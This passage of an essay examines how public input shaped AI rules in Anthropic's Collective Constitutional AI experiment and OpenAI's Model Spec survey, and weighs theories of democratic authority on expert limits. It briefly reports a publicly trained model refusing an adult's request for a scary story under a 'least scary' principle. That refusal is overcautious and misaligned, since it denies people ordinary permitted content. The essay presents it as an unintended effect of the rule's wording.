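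One of the experiment's best-known findings is that the public's constitution and the company's overlapped by roughly half. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* illustrates the overlap with a principle about respecting human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment. That principle came from a seed statement that the organisers had based on the company's constitution. Participants supported it strongly, by 95 percent in one group and 85 percent in the other, but they had not come up with it independently. Only five of the 75 principles originated this way, too few to account for most of the overlap.

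The seed examples may have had more influence on what people wrote. In pilots without them, participants proposed rules outside the scope of the exercise. The seeds corrected this, but they may also have shaped the content of proposals. One seed, that the AI should be careful about balancing both sides of controversial political issues, failed with a score of 0.64. A participant then proposed that the AI "always provide balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum", which passed with a score of 0.73. That person may have been improving on the seed or may never have seen it. To find out how much seeds matter, organisers would have to give different seeds to randomly chosen groups and compare the resulting constitutions.

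### Popular statements that disappeared

The organisers say they left statements out of the constitution because of low agreement or a lack of consensus, but some statements with high scores were also left out. Of the 117 people who voted on "AI should cite the sources of the information it is providing, when possible", 111 agreed, and its score of 0.91 was among the highest in the file. The constitution has no principle about citing sources, and the nearest one is about encouraging users to look at other sources. "The AI should speak all languages" scored 0.80 and "AI should be watched but be useful to everyone" scored 0.78, and neither has a counterpart in the constitution.

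Huang and colleagues mention that they filtered for statements they could turn into training principles, which may explain the removals. A model can't learn a language from a constitution, and somebody has to watch an AI from outside. The removal of the citation rule is harder to explain this way, because "Choose the response that best cites its sources" would have fitted the format. The organisers might have feared, reasonably, that a 2023 chatbot would respond by inventing references, or they may have overlooked the rule. Whatever the reason, they made a substantive change after the vote by removing a rule that almost every voter wanted, and neither the paper nor Anthropic's post discusses it.

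The organisers then merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had proposed it without seeing one another's versions. For example, they turned ten statements about objectivity into four principles. Anthropic's constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". Repetition may be accidental, but it can also show what people care about most, and the organisers admitted they were not sure they had made the right choice.

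Rewording the rules for training also changed what some of them meant. "AI should never control humans" became part of "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". The participant had proposed a prohibition, but the grader model only has to compare answers, so it can follow the new rule by picking the less controlling of two controlling answers.

An accepted principle could still have little effect if it was irrelevant to the training prompts. For example, a model cannot learn much from a principle about accessibility for disabled people if none of the prompts involves disability. The organisers used the same prompts for the public's constitution as for the company's, and later called this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts.

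### What the trained model showed

The organisers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other the company's. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public's model and 72.4 for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public's model showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions of a standard bias test, especially disability. Its answers to political questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

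In a December 2023 memo for policymakers summarizing their work, Huang and colleagues reported that people found the two models equally helpful and harmless.

The conference paper the following year reported a less clear result for harmlessness. The models were 22 points apart on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. The difference was only just statistically significant and apparently favoured the company's model. With a gap of that size, the higher-rated model wins about 53 percent of comparisons.

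None of these tests measured whether the models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025) reviewed the field and found that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. The best evidence from the experiment is anecdotal. When asked for a very scary story about death, the company's model began one, while the public's model declined, consistent with a principle to choose the "least scary" response. The people who voted for that principle probably did not mean to deny scary stories to adults who ask for them. The organisers suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour so that they can see what an abstract rule would do.

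Huang and colleagues write that their choices about scoring, cut-off, merging and wording could undermine the claim that the principles represent the public's values, and they avoid saying that the results express the will of Americans as a whole. The memo for policymakers was less careful. It called the result a "publicly-designed AI constitution" and said that the organisers had "consolidated" people's submissions, but did not mention that moderators had deleted most of them.

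### OpenAI's survey of its Model Spec

OpenAI gave the public less room to propose rules in its 2025 survey, but it applied the results to the document that governs its products. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that the company had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for judging the responses.

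OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, as its mention of "pairwise preferences" suggests, random rankings would have agreed with people's 50 percent of the time. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's than the text of the Model Spec alone would have. Most disagreements concerned the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

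Participants did not draft the changes. In one method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. For instance, the researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

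The proposals then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, reproduces one change that OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allowed political content on any topic, politician or party, provided it was for a broad or unspecified audience. This made the rule clearer but kept its main limit, a ban on content that exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

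OpenAI held back in two areas where participants wanted more freedom:

| What many participants supported | OpenAI's reason for not adopting it |
|---|---|
| Political content tailored to particular audiences | The risk that people would use it for individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | The company agreed in principle but needed more research and product work on safeguards |

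Participants never had a proper chance to consider the serious objection to tailored political content, because OpenAI asked them to judge one conversation at a time. A single message written for, say, retired teachers looks harmless. The danger comes from a campaign that sends a different message to each of a million voters. OpenAI left this risk out of the survey, then overruled the answers partly because of it. It could have described the risk to participants and asked them again, which would have shown whether they disagreed with the company or just lacked information it had.

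In October 2025, less than two months after publishing the study, OpenAI changed course and said it would allow erotic content for adults, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told critics that the company was not the "moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. The survey may have encouraged this decision, but OpenAI had already intended to move in that direction, so participants' support alone does not explain it.

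The two projects restricted the public at nearly opposite points:

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|
| What people responded to | Short rules, 21 of them from the organisers | Prompts and answers chosen by the company |
| What they could add | Rules for others to vote on | Reasons and criteria, which others did not vote on |
| Who drafted the final rules | Researchers, staying close to participants' wording | A researcher or an AI model |
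| What decided the outcome | Mostly a score calculated from the votes | The company's internal review |
| What the rules governed | A model trained for research | OpenAI's products |

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), many changes to the Spec have come from public feedback, through forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The public can therefore influence proposals but has no vote on which ones to accept.

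## When expert limits are compatible with public authority

OpenAI's staff made the final decisions on the Model Spec, and in the constitution experiment a moderator decided which rules people could vote on. Companies are free to work this way with their own products. But a company that wants to present the result as the public's has to show that people kept some authority over the limits, or at least had good reason to accept them. Political theorists have long disagreed about what that requires, though they were mostly writing about governments.

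### Control of the agenda

In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) imagines an association whose members consider one another equally qualified to run it. To be political equals, he says, they all need a chance to argue for their views and learn about the alternatives, an equal vote, and final control over the agenda. In a state, nearly all adults must have these rights.

To show why members should control the agenda, Dahl imagines a plot by a few members who secretly believe that the largest property owners should always get their way. They propose a constitution with free discussion and equal votes, but members may discuss and vote only on matters that an executive committee has put on the agenda, and only the largest property owners may join the committee. The votes are counted honestly, but no proposal that threatens the owners ever comes up. A company could do the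 same in a survey with a representative sample and a balanced briefing by controlling which proposals people can vote on.

Dahl allows members of an association to leave agenda-setting to others as long as they can take it back. He treats expertise in the same way: a patient can follow a doctor's recommendations without giving the doctor the power to decide on the treatment. A researcher may therefore shorten a list of considerations if the public can find out what is missing and restore it. Dahl's test rules out even a sensible cut if nobody can discover or reverse it. Most surveys fail this test because respondents answer once and alone. Dahl accepts that no real association fully meets his standards and uses them to compare imperfect ones. It is fair to compare surveys in the same way.

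*Agenda Democracy* (2023) argues that an agenda includes more than the final options. In a survey, the agenda would also include the scenarios, examples and seed statements.

### Reasons that others could accept

Dahl's members can vote for any reason they like, but Rawls (1997) limits the reasons citizens should offer one another when they settle fundamental political questions. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he argues that free people will always disagree about religion and morality, so they should offer reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He calls this the criterion of reciprocity. For example, the theologian Michael Servetus could understand John Calvin's reason for wanting to burn him at the stake, but nobody could expect him to accept it.

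Rawls limits this idea in ways that make it a weak justification for a pre-filter, even though it seems to support one. The idea applies to judges, officials and candidates for office, not to discussion among citizens. Ordinary citizens should ideally think as if they were legislators, but he insists that this is only a moral duty, because a legal one would violate freedom of speech. The idea covers constitutional questions and basic justice, so it would have little to do with a chatbot's tone. People may also argue from their religion or philosophy at any time if they eventually add reasons that others could share, as Rawls thinks the American abolitionists did.

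Rawls would therefore let a public official refuse to act on some of the reasons respondents gave, and would let a researcher ask respondents to think like legislators. But if a moderator deletes a proposal such as "The AI should follow the Ten Commandments" as sectarian, the moderator will never learn whether the participant had a further reason that atheists could accept.

Rawls treats secular moral theories just like religious ones. This raises a difficulty for the Oxford philosophers, who screen public judgments with Kantian and utilitarian theories. They could reply that they look for agreement among several theories, much as Rawls looks for principles that people can support from different starting points. Even so, an official could not justify dropping an answer just by saying that it conflicts with Kant's theory.

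The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, thinks even Rawls's mild restriction is unfair. Its supporters say it is oppressive to live under principles you do not accept, but Christiano replies that it can be just as oppressive to live in a society that ignores the principles you do accept. For example, someone who believes people should get what they deserve would have to respect the property of owners they consider undeserving. Christiano would let citizens argue from whatever reasons they think are correct, partly because a society can learn from the contest between good and bad ideas.

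Christiano's account of sexual harassment shows how a fixed list could miss a harm that people don't yet clearly understand. For a long time, even women silenced by sexual talk in the office may not have clearly understood its effect, and the concept of sexual harassment took decades to develop. Experts who listed the admissible complaints about office life before then would probably have left it out.

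### Expertise and authority

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2009) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People who reasonably doubt that someone is an expert have not been given a justification they can accept for that person's rule. *Political Authority and Expertise* adds that good enough expertise on complex political issues often does not exist.

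Estlund requires a justification to be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Some views are disqualified, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule others, and objections that depend on them carry no weight. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. An expert may therefore disregard a racist objection to a limit, but may not disregard an objection merely because it is mistaken.

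Estlund also thinks a procedure needs more than fairness to have authority. A coin toss is fair, since everyone equally has no influence over the result, but nobody would want to make laws that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because evidence and cross-examination make a correct verdict more likely. This comparison supports limits that visibly improve a survey, such as removing spam or correcting a false statement. Judges also keep some evidence from juries, but they follow published rules, and lawyers can argue about how those rules apply. A moderator who deletes statements privately gives participants no published rules and no chance to object.

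Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, proposes that citizens choose a society's aims, including how to trade one off against another, and that officials and experts find ways to achieve those aims. He does not deny that some people have better moral judgment than others, but he argues that a society with deep moral disagreements has no public standard for identifying them. On this view, an engineer may reject a rule because no system could follow it, but not because they think its aim is foolish.

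The line between aims and means is harder to draw in practice. Holst and Molander argue in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise* that questions of fact and value are logically distinct, even though policymaking usually mixes them. For example, an organiser who calls a rule "not feasible" may mean that nobody can implement it or that it would cost too much. The first is purely a matter for engineers, but the second is a trade-off, and Christiano leaves trade-offs to citizens.

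Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies similar ideas to AI. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they could not prove it to everybody, so building it into powerful systems would impose it on people who disagreed. He would instead look for principles that people consider fair. Researchers could look for them in what different cultures already agree on, in what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, or through voting and discussion. Voting can add people's active endorsement, which a good argument can't, and that endorsement makes the principles binding in a way they would not otherwise be. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also requires a fair process and active endorsement.

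Gabriel still allows some limits on what a majority may choose. AI may need constraints against oppressive practices, even those that a society widely supports, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. That warning applies to experts as well as to the public. Gabriel also says a fair process should not give one party an arbitrary advantage. A company breaks that rule if it removes proposals because they threaten its business.

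### Testing the five grounds

The five grounds for limiting what people may consider differ in how easily someone outside the project can check them.

| Ground | Who can check it | What would defeat it | Could respondents accept it by their own standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Any independent lawyer | The law does not cover the case, or has changed | Usually, if they can help to change the law |
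| Technical infeasibility | Engineers with no stake in the project | A working example, or a reworded rule that a system can follow | Yes, if nobody could carry out the rule |
| Limited attention | Other researchers, by running a pilot | Respondents manage a longer list | Yes, if the cuts do not favour one side |
| Factual error | Specialists in the subject | Better data, or answers that stay the same after correction | Usually, since few people want to rely on a mistake |
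| Moral wrongness | Nobody whose authority all sides recognise | An argument might, but no fact alone would | Only if they share the moral view or would come to share it |

A legal limit usually applies to the decision, not the survey. If a statute forbids allocating kidneys by race, a transplant network can't follow a public preference for doing so, but it may still be able to ask whether people support the law. It would need a reason other than the statute to leave that question out.

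Limited attention rarely justifies removing a factor altogether, because different respondents can see different factors. Suppose researchers have 12 factors, but people can handle only six. If they show each of 1,000 respondents a random six, about 500 people will see any given factor, and about 227 will see any given pair:

1,000 × (6 × 5) / (12 × 11) ≈ 227

The estimates will be less precise than if everyone saw everything, and people may guess at what they can't see. But the organisers do not have to decide in advance which six matter.

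When organisers want to exclude a consideration because it rests on a factual error, they can correct the error and ask again. A respondent who keeps the same answer was probably relying on something else. Respondents also need a way to judge the experts who correct them. Holst and Molander discuss several signs that non-specialists can use, including how well an expert answers opponents, the expert's past record, and whether other experts agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the others only repeated the first expert's opinion.

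Moral exclusions need the most justification because none of these checks can settle them. People who disagree about one have no independent authority to consult, and in Christiano's terms, the experts are choosing aims. A moral exclusion is easiest to defend when respondents themselves reject the consideration, as nearly all of Bigman and Gray's respondents did with gender. Otherwise, the organisers need an argument that does not depend on their being wiser than the public.

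### Rights that no survey should decide

The best argument for such limits is that minorities' rights should not depend on a survey. If 1,000 people vote to put one racial group last in line for kidneys, they are deciding what happens to other people's bodies, and members of that group should not have to win a vote to receive equal treatment. Experts can therefore defend this limit as protecting people from the public, without claiming a right to govern it.

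The economist Bryan Caplan put a similar point to Estlund about trade in a 2006 exchange in Cato Unbound. In *The Bossy Majority*, Caplan argued that economists who stop a majority from imposing a tariff are mainly preventing it from bossing consumers around. Estlund answered in *On Bosses* that the majority and the economists would both be bosses, and that either could be legitimate, but not just because they knew best. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, Caplan replied that knowing best seemed a better qualification than having more people on your side, and that Estlund's defence of democracy was close to circular.

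The reasoning can become circular, because an organiser who can declare opponents disqualified can make any limit look acceptable to everyone who remains. Estlund gives examples of disqualified views but no complete list, so an organiser should stay close to Estlund's clearest case, views that deny other people's equal standing, and should not extend the label to views that are merely harsh or old-fashioned.

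Christiano gives minority rights a firmer basis. He supports democracy because it publicly treats people as equals, and argues that equal liberal rights and a basic economic minimum do the same. A majority that violates these rights undermines the principle that gave its decision authority, so the decision loses that authority. Gabriel also suggests human rights as a source of principles for AI, though he notes that rights against harm have much more support worldwide than rights to goods and services.

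This argument justifies ruling out discriminatory results, but it is a weaker reason to hide the subject, because the hospital network can protect patients by announcing that race will not affect who gets a kidney, whatever people say. Christiano would let citizens argue for an idea that violates equality, but not put it into effect. Asking can still do harm, because it insults patients and a published majority against them could encourage discrimination elsewhere. If earlier surveys show that nearly everybody rejects the factor, the network can leave it out and say so.

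### What the safeguards achieve

Publishing the criteria beforehand makes it harder for organisers to invent a rule after seeing an answer they dislike. But vague criteria such as "irrelevant" leave a moderator free to decide almost anything. Two people can test the criteria by applying them separately and comparing their decisions. They should allow for agreement by chance. If each removed 70 percent of statements at random, they would still agree on about 58 percent of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

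A public log lists every removed statement and the reason for removing it. Anthropic's partner published only examples, so outsiders had to guess how many of the removed statements were duplicates. After another philosopher, Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, criticised his work, Christiano added the condition that citizens need reasonable confidence that experts are pursuing the citizens' aims, and some signal when they are not. A log helps to meet this condition. Few people would read it, but a journalist or a rival researcher could report problems. Organisers can withhold the text of abusive statements and let an auditor inspect them. The log should also include factors that the organisers considered and dropped while drafting the survey, so that it covers the pre-filter.

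An option to reject a factor or the whole question lets respondents set a limit themselves. It can also show that a majority of those who chose an answer is a minority of the whole sample. If 40 percent say that nobody should rank patients this way, and 60 percent of the others choose patient A, only 36 percent of the sample chose A. Respondents cannot use this option to add a missing factor, so the survey also needs a space for that.

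An independent moderator has less reason to protect the sponsor's business, although the sponsor may still choose and pay the moderator. The moderator may also be biased in ordinary ways, which are harder for outsiders to detect than a financial interest. The blog post *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) argues that the choice of experts strongly affects citizens' juries and that opposing sides should therefore prepare the briefs. Organisers could likewise appoint two moderators with opposing views and remove a statement only if both agree.

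A second vote on the filtered list comes closest to the control that Dahl wanted, if voters can see which statements were removed and restore some of them. For example, they might vote again on any deleted statement that 5 percent of participants asked to bring back. If voters can't restore statements, they may approve a list only because the alternative is no list. A vote on the whole list can also reveal the problem that List and Pettit described, in which each item wins a majority but nobody wants the combination.

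Researchers can check whether a limit affected the result by repeating the exercise with different sets of admissible considerations. They could randomly assign 1,000 people to each of two versions of a survey. If opinion is fairly evenly divided, a gap of more than about 4.4 percentage points between the versions is unlikely to be due to chance. With a conjoint experiment on six factors, they could also use one set of answers to estimate the result under each of the 63 possible lists of one or more factors, though this would not show how people guess at facts hidden from them. If the result stays the same, critics have less reason to object to the limit, but a change would not show which version was right.

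Publishing criteria and keeping a log take few resources, so an organiser has no good excuse for omitting them. The second vote takes more, but it is the only one of these safeguards that lets the public overrule the organisers.

### A triage survey without criminal records

Suppose a regional health authority plans to use an AI system to recommend which emergency patients should get the last intensive care beds. The authority surveys the public on what the system should weigh, such as urgency and the chance of survival. Someone on the drafting team wants to leave criminal record out of the survey.

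The legal argument depends on whether the authority can name a law that forbids hospitals to use criminal records in this way. If it can, the system must ignore those records, but the survey could still ask about them. The argument that using them is infeasible looks more promising, because emergency doctors do not normally have police files and some patients arrive without identification. But a government could link police and hospital databases, so the real objection is cost, privacy or morality.

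People's limited attention offers some support for expert limits. Few people in Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey mentioned criminal record unprompted, though the authority could still show that factor to a random part of the sample. Some answers may come from a mistaken belief that former offenders are less likely to survive. The authority can correct that belief, but the correction would not affect someone who thinks a violent criminal deserves a bed less than anyone else.

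The theories differ on the remaining argument, which is moral. Rawls says that distributing income by people's moral worth is not a proper or workable political aim. He was not discussing hospital beds, but his reasoning applies easily to them because citizens disagree about what makes a person good, and a doctor cannot assess a patient's character in an emergency. A public authority can therefore refuse to act on desert. That alone does not justify barring respondents from mentioning it, and Christiano uses desert as an example of a belief that citizens should be free to argue from.

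Estlund's test makes silence harder to justify. The view that a murderer should get lower priority than other patients is unlike the claim that one race should rule another, so it probably qualifies, and the authority cannot dismiss it by claiming to know better. Dahl would want the public to be able to raise the issue.

The case for protecting patients is much stronger. If emergency care belongs to the basic minimum that Christiano thinks everyone is owed, a majority has no authority to take it away from people with a criminal record. People behind a veil of ignorance would also have reason to reject the use of criminal records in triage, since any of them might turn out to have a conviction. And if members of one racial group are convicted more often, a criminal record would act as a proxy for race.

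Respondents might well accept the limit themselves. Most of the British adults surveyed by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues thought past crimes were irrelevant to who should get a liver. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg found disagreement about whether crime should matter in kidney allocation, and neither study covered emergency beds.

The authority may therefore forbid the system from using criminal records. It may also leave them out of the patient comparisons if it tells respondents to assume that neither patient has a criminal record, so that they don't guess. But it should ask separately whether a criminal record ought to matter, and include "no" and "this question should not be asked" among the possible answers. Before anyone responds, it should announce that a majority for "yes" will not affect patients' care.

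If most people say no, the authority can say that the public agrees with the limit. If most say yes, it keeps the limit and explains openly why it overruled them. Asking could do harm, since former offenders who see a hostile result in the news might hesitate to go to hospital. An authority that considers this risk too high can skip the question, but then it cannot claim to know that the public agrees.

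### What organisers may claim afterwards

Organisers can claim that "the public chose this" only if their sample represents the people the decision will affect, and participants could add considerations, reject the question and restore what moderators removed. The sponsor must also have agreed to follow the result, so a company that keeps a veto cannot make this claim, even if it never uses the veto. Because a sample only stands in for the public, people outside it also need some way to reopen the decision.

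A careful organiser can realistically hope to claim that the public chose an outcome within stated limits. The claim holds only if participants know the main limits before they answer, the organiser publishes who set them and why, and the answers decide the outcome within those limits. The constitution experiment came fairly close, since votes determined most of the selection, but the organisers also dropped popular statements after the vote without explaining each removal. The triage survey would qualify if the authority committed to following the public's ranking of the remaining factors.

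"Experts consulted the public" is the accurate description when the sponsor may accept or reject the public's views, as OpenAI did with its survey. Consultation is respectable because it can expose mistakes and improve a policy, and a sponsor may have good reasons for keeping the decision, such as legal responsibility for the product. But the sponsor then has to defend the result as its own decision.

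Whichever claim organisers make, the limits belong next to the result, because most readers won't read the appendix. The health authority might write: "We asked 2,000 adults how to rank patients for intensive care, and most put the chance of survival first. We had already decided that criminal records would not count."
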